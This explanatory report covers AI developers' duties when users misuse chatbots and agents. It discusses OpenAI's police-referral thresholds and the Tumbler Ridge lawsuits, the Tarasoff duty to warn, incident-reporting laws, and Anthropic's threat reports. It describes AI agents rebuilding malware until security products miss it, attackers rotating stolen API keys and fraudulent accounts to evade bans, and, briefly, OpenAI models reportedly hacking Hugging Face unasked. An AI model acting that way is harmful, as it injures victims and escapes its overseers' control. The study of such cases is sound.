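Three imaginary users show how the old and new thresholds differ. The first names a manager as the target, a rifle as the weapon and a day for the attack, and meets both thresholds. The second describes a school shooting night after night, asks about guns and mentions having nothing to live for, but names no school or date. The old threshold would probably have excluded this user, but the new one may not. The third asks for help with a chapter about a school shooting and talks mostly about the characters. This user should not be referred under either threshold, although a poor reviewer could confuse them with the second.

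Under the new threshold, reviewers must still judge whether violence may be near, but they can now infer this from the user's state of mind and behaviour. This gives them more discretion and more room for error, either by reporting users who pose no threat or by failing to report those who do.

OpenAI says that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. This admission is important because it means the account contained enough to justify a referral under a rule that OpenAI now considers sensible. It does not prove that the original decision was careless, because whoever reviewed the account again knew about the shooting, and violent remarks look far more like a plan once a shooting has happened.

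A developer that loosens its criteria for warning the police has good reason to reopen the cases it closed under the stricter criteria. In February 2026 O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago". *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. That would have taken far less work than searching every conversation again, because the list was short and people had already read the worst passages. O'Leary does not mention such a review.

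### The Tarasoff rule

In the United States, a person generally has no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, even if a phone call would be enough to prevent it. The main exception is a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the person in danger, such as a jailer's with a prisoner or a school's with its pupils.

The plaintiffs rely on a California case about a psychologist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the therapist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

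In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court decided that the parents of a woman killed by a patient could sue his therapists. It held that the relationship between therapist and patient is special enough to create a duty to a third person. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

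California has since narrowed the rule. A statute makes therapists liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In a 1980 case, a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable child.

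The same court set out a general test in 2021, in a case about a sports coach who abused young athletes. A plaintiff must first show a special relationship or something else that creates a duty to protect. If the plaintiff does, the court then asks whether policy factors, such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy the burden would be, count against the duty.

### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

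British Columbia's leading claim against OpenAI is that the company negligently failed to warn the police. Sharma (2026), a consultant who read the complaint, notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied the Tarasoff duty to an AI company. The lawyer Lee calls failure to warn a real but difficult theory. Lee points out that the province alleges OpenAI's own staff recognised the danger and knew whom to call, not that the company failed to predict something unpredictable.

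OpenAI denies that it has the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it also denied a duty to warn and argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, because people at the company read at least some of the conversations.

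The comparison with a therapist has weaknesses. A therapist is trained to assess patients, meets them in person and usually knows their names. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its employees never read most of their conversations. If every user had a special relationship with the company, the exception would apply so widely that it would replace the general rule.

But some features of the relationship favour the plaintiffs. Users tell chatbots things they might tell a therapist, and the chatbots answer. The company keeps a written record, can cut users off and employs people to assess threats. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, has said that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who presented herself as a minor with mental health problems.

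A court could therefore limit the duty to cases in which a trained reviewer has read the conversations and concluded that the user is dangerous. Developers would then not have a therapist's duty for every customer. This limit closely fits the plaintiffs' version of events, but it would help them much less if OpenAI's version is true and the reviewers found no credible plan. The identity of the victims could also be an obstacle. "Students at this school" is a much narrower group than "children in the neighbourhood", but it is unclear whether the shooter's conversations identified the school.

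Two of the province's other claims do not depend on a comparison with a therapist. One is negligent undertaking, which means voluntarily taking on a protective task and doing it badly. OpenAI had publicly promised to look for threats and refer serious ones. Sharma observes that the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on that promise. The other claim is negligent entrustment, which normally covers people who hand something dangerous, such as a car, to someone they know is unfit to use it. The province argues that OpenAI again supplied ChatGPT to a user it had banned for violence. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting.

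### Where the lawsuits stand

As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to move the cases out of California. It argued that courts in British Columbia are best placed to hear them because the shooting involves the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health services, and the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A move would matter legally because a Canadian court would not have to follow *Tarasoff*, a California precedent.

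OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the cases on the ground that it had no duty to warn. A less redacted version of this motion became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In deciding such a motion, the judge would normally assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask whether they would amount to a valid case. The ruling would therefore not show whether the allegations about overruled staff are true.

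The public may soon see more of the evidence. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). But on 3 December Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted conversations secret. She allowed the parties to hide references to living people and instructions for making weapons, and ordered them to negotiate over the complete logs.

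The province wants money and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It seeks to recover what it spent on policing, health care and counselling, and on demolishing and replacing the school, but gives no total. For its lawsuits against tobacco and opioid companies, the province passed special statutes that let it recover such costs directly. This time it relies on California's ordinary common law. It repeatedly calls the costs "extraordinary" and "non-recurring". Sharma infers that it probably does so because it expects OpenAI to argue that a government cannot sue to recover the cost of public services.

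### Must report, or may report?

Legislators could settle the question without waiting for the courts. American law already offers two models for companies that find evidence of serious crime on their services.

American law requires an online service that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. The law does not require the service to search for the material. Courts have relied on that point in ruling that companies' voluntary scans are private acts, outside the constitutional limits on government searches.

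The Stored Communications Act generally bars certain online services from disclosing the contents of their users' messages, but it has an emergency exception. A service may, but does not have to, give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

| | Child abuse material | Emergency disclosure |
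|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Knowledge of apparent illegal material | Good-faith belief in an emergency that endangers someone |
| Must the company report? | Yes | No, but it may |
| Must it search? | No | No |
| What it has to judge | What an image or file shows | What a person may do next |

The last row shows why lawmakers cannot simply extend the first model to threats of violence. Possessing an abusive image is a crime, and software can recognise known images by comparing them with a list. Writing about a shooting is usually legal, and comparing text with a list cannot identify the writers who intend to carry one out. A law requiring companies to report "known threats" would still need to define a threat, which is the question OpenAI's reviewers had to decide.

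The emergency exception has the opposite fault of leaving the decision entirely to the company. It may also be too narrow for OpenAI's new criteria, because a user who names no time or place might be dangerous without creating an emergency that requires disclosure without delay. The exception's limits matter only if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep the shooter's logs sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. A statute that clearly allowed good-faith referrals would remove the doubt without requiring anyone to report.

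### Would a broad duty do more good than harm?

The first argument for requiring companies to report dangerous users is that reporting could save lives. A referral in June 2025 would have given the Royal Canadian Mounted Police eight months to speak to the shooter and her family, check whether she could get guns and involve mental health services. Banning her account did not alert the police, and she got round the ban by opening another account.

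David Eby, British Columbia's premier, says that the shooting could have been prevented. He may be right, but nobody can know this from the chat logs alone. The chance that a referral prevents an attack is the chance that the user would carry one out, multiplied by the chance that the police, if warned, could stop it. Police can fail to prevent a killing even after a warning, as they did in Tarasoff's case, when they had been told about the killer and had released him.

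Eby's other argument doesn't depend on how this case would have turned out. Global News reported that he called for one national minimum because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when nothing happens to a company that misses them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, similarly complained to Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them. Without a common rule, the chance of a warning also depends on which chatbot a would-be attacker uses.

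However, companies would also report some people by mistake. Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system flags mostly innocent users, and a mistaken report does more harm than a wrongly blocked request. Police officers, possibly armed, might arrive at the home of a teenager who had described a nightmare. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warned that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people type into chatbots, including messages from users with mental health problems.

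A badly designed penalty would make over-reporting worse. If a company is fined for each threat it fails to report but not for needless referrals, its cheapest policy is to report every doubtful case. The police would then have to find the few serious cases among many more reports, and could miss someone they would have noticed if the company had been more selective.

Surveillance is a separate objection, because it would apply even if every referral were correct. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. One difference is that the company's own system takes part in a chatbot conversation and may be helping with the plan. This strengthens the case for scanning conversations, but not necessarily for telling the government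 about them. Sharon Polsky, the president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

Fear of being reported might also stop people from asking for help. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* argued that a duty to warn would keep dangerous patients out of treatment, or make them less open in it, and so lead to more violence. Similarly, a user who hides violent thoughts from a chatbot will not see its advice to call a helpline. But some of these users would confide in a friend or doctor instead, and others already assume that the company is watching. None of the critics BetaKit interviewed estimated the size of this effect, so it is a reason for caution but too uncertain to rule out every duty.

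These objections are much stronger against a broad duty than against a narrow one. A law could require a referral only when a trained person has read the conversation and believes that the user may soon seriously injure someone. It could require companies to send referrals to specialists in threat assessment, who would decide whether to involve the local police, and it could protect companies that report or decline to report in good faith. Companies could publish how many users they refer and how many referrals prove justified. Geist, who thought OpenAI's high threshold sounded "quite reasonable", also wants companies to be more open about their standards. The main weakness of a narrow duty is that a company could avoid it by employing fewer reviewers, so the law would also have to set some minimum standard for monitoring.

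Even this narrow duty would have required OpenAI to report the shooter if the plaintiffs' account of the facts is correct. It might not have required a report if, as OpenAI says, the reviewers saw no imminent danger.

### Warning the likely victim

When a user is planning violence, it is usually better to warn the police than the victim. A developer may know only a first name or a nickname, and it cannot check whether the user owns a gun or has a history of stalking. A message from an unfamiliar company could also frighten the victim without making them safer. If the user has clearly identified a person and the danger is immediate, the developer should tell the police who that person is, so that officers can reach them.

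Computer attacks are different because the target's network address often appears in the requests. In the earlier example of the stolen company files, the developer could have told the company on Monday that someone was looking for weaknesses in its old file-transfer program. It would not have needed to name the user or decide whether the user was a criminal. If the user was a consultant the company had hired, the warning would have taken up a few minutes of everyone's time. A duty to warn is therefore much easier to justify when a user probes a network for weaknesses than when a user talks about violence, even though the potential harm is usually smaller.

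### What Canada has proposed

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and threatened to change the law. Canada's privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. In response, OpenAI promised to set up a direct line to Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and regularly check the thresholds of its automated systems.

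In June 2026 Canada's federal government announced an AI strategy and introduced a privacy bill and an online safety bill (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). The online safety bill, C-34, would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", with measures to reduce harmful content and protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026).

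A crisis protocol need not involve the police. It could mean showing the user a helpline, alerting a human reviewer or making a referral. These measures affect privacy very differently. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step and said its effect would depend on the details.

British Columbia's attorney general said the bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). When the province sued OpenAI in September, she said she had also written to federal ministers to propose changes to the Criminal Code to hold people responsible for what AI systems do.

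## What does a developer owe after an incident?

When a warning comes too late or not at all, the developer can still limit the damage. It may have the fullest record of what an attacker did, while the victim does not yet know about the break-in. The developer then has duties even if it did nothing wrong, like a bystander who can easily help.

Most of what developers now do after criminals misuse their models is voluntary, because reporting laws cover only rare and extreme events.

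### The steps of a response

A full response has six steps. The developer cuts off access, preserves the evidence, tells victims and authorities, shares technical signs of the attack with other firms, repairs the safeguard and publishes an account of the incident. In practice the steps overlap, and some interfere with others.

Closing an account ends the model's help at once. When investigators delay, it is usually because they don't know how many accounts the attacker has. Closing the only one they have found alerts the attacker, who can then move to the others, but waiting lets the attack continue with the developer's help. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them over a ten-day period. That is probably the right choice once an intruder is inside a victim's network, because each further day does the victim more harm.

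Staff should copy the records before or while closing the account. The records can show which machines the attacker reached and which passwords the attacker collected, and the victim needs to know both. The main obstacle is automatic deletion, which may already have erased records from the first days of the attack that could show how the attacker got in. Sometimes another company holds the records, as AWS does for some customers. The records may also show that the developer ignored an alert, so a developer that fears a lawsuit has a selfish reason to let them be deleted.

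Victims who learn of a breach quickly can change their passwords and shut the intruder out. But the developer has to identify them before it can warn them, and they may mistake an unexpected message about stolen passwords for a scam. The developer should first notify victims who can still prevent a loss, even if its investigation is incomplete. The authorities can help it reach the others, particularly when the victim is a foreign ministry or an army.

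Other firms can search their records for technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses and fake websites the attacker used, to find the same attacker on their own services. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement for sharing this kind of information, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, but only if they relate to national security or public safety, as advanced hacking does. It probably would not cover an ordinary fraudster banned by one company.

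Repairing the safeguard protects others from the same harm, but it takes time because the developer first has to test a new classifier for false positives. Retraining the model will not help much if the fault lies elsewhere, such as when a thief has used a customer's password.

Publishing an account of the incident warns people the developer could not reach and lets outsiders judge how well the developer handled it. The developer may have to wait until the police have finished, and it should leave out details that would teach the method to others. Anthropic says it shares its findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", which leaves the decision to the company. Its published list of steps does not mention telling victims, although the company has told them in several cases.

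### An espionage operation that repaired its own tools

Both of the main cases here come from a report on misuse that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. The first concerns a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian state espionage. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group.

Security programs recognise malicious software, or malware, partly by features they have seen before. Once they recognise a tool, its owner normally has to spend time and money building another. The group GTG-20006 had AI agents do this work. They checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that such an attacker could, at least in theory, get round new defences faster than defenders can produce them.

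Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, military and intelligence bodies, embassies and makers of drone parts. The group took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and emails from at least eight organisations. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

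It is unclear how long the operation ran, because Anthropic gives no start or end date. It says only that it stopped all the operations in the report between December 2025 and August 2026. Microsoft described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so at least that part of the operation had begun by then.

Anthropic's account of its response is just as general. It states that in every case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It does not specify which accounts it closed in this case or whether it told the victims. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it banned the accounts in each case.

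A ban could slow the group down, because without a model to rebuild its malware after each detection, it would have to do that work by hand again. But an intelligence service could probably connect the same system to another model. The ban also could not recover the emails or the drone software, or remove the devices that the group had registered inside victims' systems to keep its access. Only the victims could remove those devices, and only if they knew about them, so notifying victims matters more than closing the accounts quickly.

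Sharing a description of one malicious file is of little use once agents have rewritten the file. Information about the group's websites, choice of targets and habits should stay useful for longer, because these take more effort to change.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

The second case involves GTG-50014, Anthropic's name for criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it.

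The attackers got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to reach the data of roughly 200 customers. Another break-in at a software supplier exposed thousands of organisations.

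The individual thefts were fast, and one took only hours from first access to bulk copying, but the misuse of Claude lasted longer. During their break-ins, the criminals stole companies' API keys, which are digital keys for AI services, and used one victim's key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service, continued an attack on a non-profit organisation and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

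Anthropic explains that a criminal can sell a stolen key, use computing power at someone else's expense, and hide, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Anthropic does not give a reason for the three weeks, but this cover may help explain them, since the account had the history of a real business and would have made the thieves look honest.

Anthropic banned accounts associated with the criminals, added measures to detect them in future, and worked with authorities, other companies and victims. It says that the stolen keys came from customers' systems and that these criminals never got into its own. When an attacker uses a stolen key rather than their own account, closing the account may also shut down an honest company's product. The developer can instead cancel the key and issue a new one, but the owner then has to find out how the first one leaked, or the criminals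 may take the second too.

Cancelling a key has no effect on data that criminals have already published or sold. The group had also created new passwords and other ways into victims' systems, so that it could return after the victims changed the old ones. Even a prompt warning might have had to pass through the software company before it reached the roughly 200 customers whose data was stolen.

### Why bans leak

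A banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did on ChatGPT. Organised users do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of sending almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many ordinary users send. In another campaign, which Anthropic attributes to people affiliated with Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts exchanged nearly 3 million messages with Claude on the busiest day, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). Those accounts averaged around 850 messages each that day, which should have made them much easier to notice.

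Both campaigns aimed to copy Claude's abilities, and most criminals could not run thousands of accounts, but they can use other people's. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen access keys. The activist's software searched for keys that companies had accidentally left in public, then switched between them so that its requests blended in with the owners' own. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Cancelling one key would have done little to stop the attacks while the others still worked.

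Thieves also sell keys to brokers, who supply resellers, who replace the keys as they run out. The resellers' customers can be victims too. Anthropic describes one reseller that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic passwords to sell to other resellers.

Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to open, but would do less to stop people from using stolen keys. A developer can also look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or the same unusual instructions.

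A ban that some people evade is still worth imposing, because it delays the attacker and may interrupt an attack at a bad moment for them. The developer is to blame if banned people keep returning by a route it knows about and could easily close, but not for every return.

### When there is no account to close

A developer can take hardly any of the six steps when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because the developer has no account to close and no records to work from. If someone else reports the misuse, the developer can pass on the warning and build better safeguards into its next model, but the attacker can keep using the old one.

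A case in Mali shows how this limits even the developer of a hosted model. Anthropic found that one subscriber, whom it believes to be a consultant working with the country's intelligence service, had used Claude to build a surveillance system. The system monitored about 25 million SIM cards across all three of Mali's mobile networks and bypassed a legal requirement to get a court order for certain records. Anthropic banned the account, but The Next Web reports that the finished system kept working because it used models running on its owner's premises instead of Claude.

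### Who has to report, to whom and how fast?

Three sets of rules require developers to report certain incidents to a government. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first in the United States. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets more exact deadlines for companies that sign it.

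| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025; the Code is voluntary |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or running in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
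| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate emergency deadline; under the Code, 10 days after a death |
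| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | Nearly the same definition | A "serious incident" |

New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Illinois has since become the third state with an incident-reporting law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also requires independent audits, which California and New York do not.

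The deadlines matter less than the definitions. In California, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

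Misuse would normally have to count as a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets two conditions. First, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

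### Does ordinary crime meet the definitions?

In California it almost never does. GTG-20006 stole secrets from governments, but people chose its targets, and there is no public evidence of deaths or of a billion-dollar loss. The thefts by ShinyHunters affiliates come closer, since AI agents did nearly all the work in one of them, but people still set the agents' goals and demanded the money. The state would also probably count each break-in separately rather than add up all the victims' losses.

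Oddly, the condition about oversight means that the more closely a criminal supervises a cyberattack, the less likely the developer is to have to report it. That makes sense in a law mainly about AI systems that act alone, but it leaves out most deliberate misuse. Weapons are the exception, because expert help with a biological weapon counts however closely a person directs the AI.

Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Fewer than 50 people were killed or injured, and a chatbot's conversations about a shooting are not among the kinds of model conduct the definition lists. The 24-hour rule would not have helped either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. New York's definitions are nearly identical, so its shorter deadline will not cover any more of these cases.

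The European definition of a serious incident is much broader. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after they learn that their model was involved. The break-in at the French retail chain might therefore qualify. However, a lawyer could argue that a system that followed a criminal's instructions did not malfunction, and someone would have to show that Claude's help led to the breach rather than merely speeding it up.

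OpenAI's experience suggests that the American definitions are too narrow even for the events they were meant to cover. In July 2026, its models hacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. SB 53 seems designed for this kind of case, but it did not cover the hack. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, says it was a mistake to pass a narrower law than he first proposed (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

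One argument for a high reporting threshold is that too many minor reports could hide the serious ones, as with referrals to the police. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, lists how to sort incident reports among the main choices California faces, but also concludes that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Developers could report large thefts promptly and send only totals for minor misuse. In November 2026 California's government recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but neither is law yet.

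The existing duties also have limited force. In California, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. New York's Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations but gives victims no right to sue under it. It also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

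### What companies tell investors

The public will not see most of these reports. California and New York both exempt them from their public-records laws, because the details could help attackers or expose trade secrets. California must publish anonymous totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Anyone who wants to know about a particular incident has to look elsewhere, such as in the disclosures companies must make to their investors.

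Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how much those documents reveal. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases of harm involving AI, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Two language models, with human checks, sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's disclosures before the event with those in its next filing.

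In half of the incidents (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven it dropped the risk from its next filing. These figures overstate how much the companies disclosed, because a general sentence about fraud counts as disclosure of any fraud. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

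Fraud, scams and manipulation are the closest of the 24 types to ordinary criminal misuse. Companies had never disclosed the risk in 42% of these incidents. In most of them, a user or another outsider had misused the system, for example to run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the people who were cheated bore the loss, and the company rarely did. Across all types, the share of incidents whose risk companies had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

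The study shows that a duty owed to investors is a poor way to learn about harm to other people, although forcing companies to publish can still change what they do. It cites evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The study does not show that the companies broke the law, since a fraud that ruins one family may be too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet. It also left out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it provides little direct evidence about the two developers discussed most here, and it did not count threat reports or confidential reports to governments.

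### Threat reports as evidence

Voluntary threat reports fill part of this gap. Anthropic's September report describes misuse that no American law required it to publish, including the three weeks of misuse on a stolen key, which reflects poorly on the company. It explains how each group worked, what kinds of organisation it attacked and which Claude models it used, information that few readers could have found elsewhere.

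Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it picked notable cases rather than typical ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is or whether it is increasing. It names few victims, which is often right, because a public list could embarrass them or attract other criminals. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic separately publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it handles. These totals show how much enforcement there is, but not how quickly the company acted in a given case or how many banned users came back.

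Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic reports. A security team can search its own network for the internet addresses and malware that Anthropic lists, and Microsoft's separate report on the method used against hotel guests supports part of Anthropic's account of GTG-20006. But outsiders cannot check how much of the work Claude did, whether the repaired safeguards work, or how many similar groups Anthropic missed, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

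Press coverage relies mostly on the same report, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. It can also overstate the report's claims. CyberScoop wrote that the Russian-linked campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure is for organisations the group targeted, including some that may have appeared only in the group's plans.

A threat report is therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but weak evidence that the developer responded well. A few dates would make the evidence about the response much stronger. For the stolen key, Anthropic could state when the thieves first used it, when its systems first raised an alert, when it cancelled the key and when it told the owner. If the alert came on the twentieth day, the fault was in detection. The company would be much more to blame if the alert came on the second day and nobody acted until the third week.

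## When would a court hold a developer liable for a user's crime?

Victims who want compensation may sue the developer because the user who committed the crime is often untraceable or has no money. The developer is easier to find and can usually pay. American courts have only begun to hear such cases, so most of the relevant law comes from older disputes about railways, guns, books and websites.

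### A negligence claim over the stolen files

In the earlier example, a user had a hosted agent map a company's servers on Monday, write break-in code on Tuesday and sort thousands of stolen files on Wednesday. If the company sued the developer for negligence, it would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is probably the easiest element to establish. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), people and companies owe a general duty of care to everyone whose body or property their activities foreseeably endanger. The injured company does not need to show the special relationship that a Tarasoff-style claim requires, because its complaint is that the developer's own system helped the user commit the crime, not that the developer failed to protect it from a stranger.

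To prove breach, the company has to show that the developer did not take reasonable care. In practice it would name a precaution the developer should have taken, such as a classifier that blocks break-in code aimed at a live server, or a faster review of Monday's alert. Courts treat violating a safety statute or departing from the industry's usual practice as strong evidence of carelessness.

To decide causation, a court would first ask whether the break-in would have happened anyway. The flaw in the company's file-transfer program was old and well known, so the developer could argue that the user would have found working code elsewhere. The company would reply that this user had never broken into anything without the agent. The developer's records might settle the matter, but the company has to know they exist. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a victim of computer crime may never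 learn that the criminal used AI. The developer therefore has a selfish reason not to warn victims, since a victim who learns of its role might sue.

Damage could be the hardest element to establish, because the general duty mainly protects people and property, and the thief only copied the files. The company's losses are the cost of the investigation, the income from customers who leave and perhaps a ransom. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income when a gas leak forced nearby residents to leave, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The company would have a better argument if the thief had wiped the servers. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing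 a serious wrong.

A developer found liable might not have to pay for the whole loss. Suppose a company loses $10 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the user, 20% to the developer and 10% to the company itself for leaving an old program exposed. The developer owes $2 million in a state where each party pays only its own share. It could owe $9 million if the state lets the victim collect the whole recoverable amount from any wrongdoer and nobody can find the user.

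### When a user's crime breaks the chain

The developer's most natural defence is that the user's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Older courts often accepted this argument when the later act was deliberate. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway had carelessly spilled petrol from a derailed tank car. A man struck a match, and the explosion injured a bystander. The state's highest court held that the railway was liable if the man had lit the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

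Modern courts usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A defendant can still be liable for harm from someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In 1970, a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder had attacked in a hallway. The landlord had cut back on security while assaults in the building were increasing. Security at an entrance is meant to keep criminals out, so the intruder's crime did not excuse the landlord.

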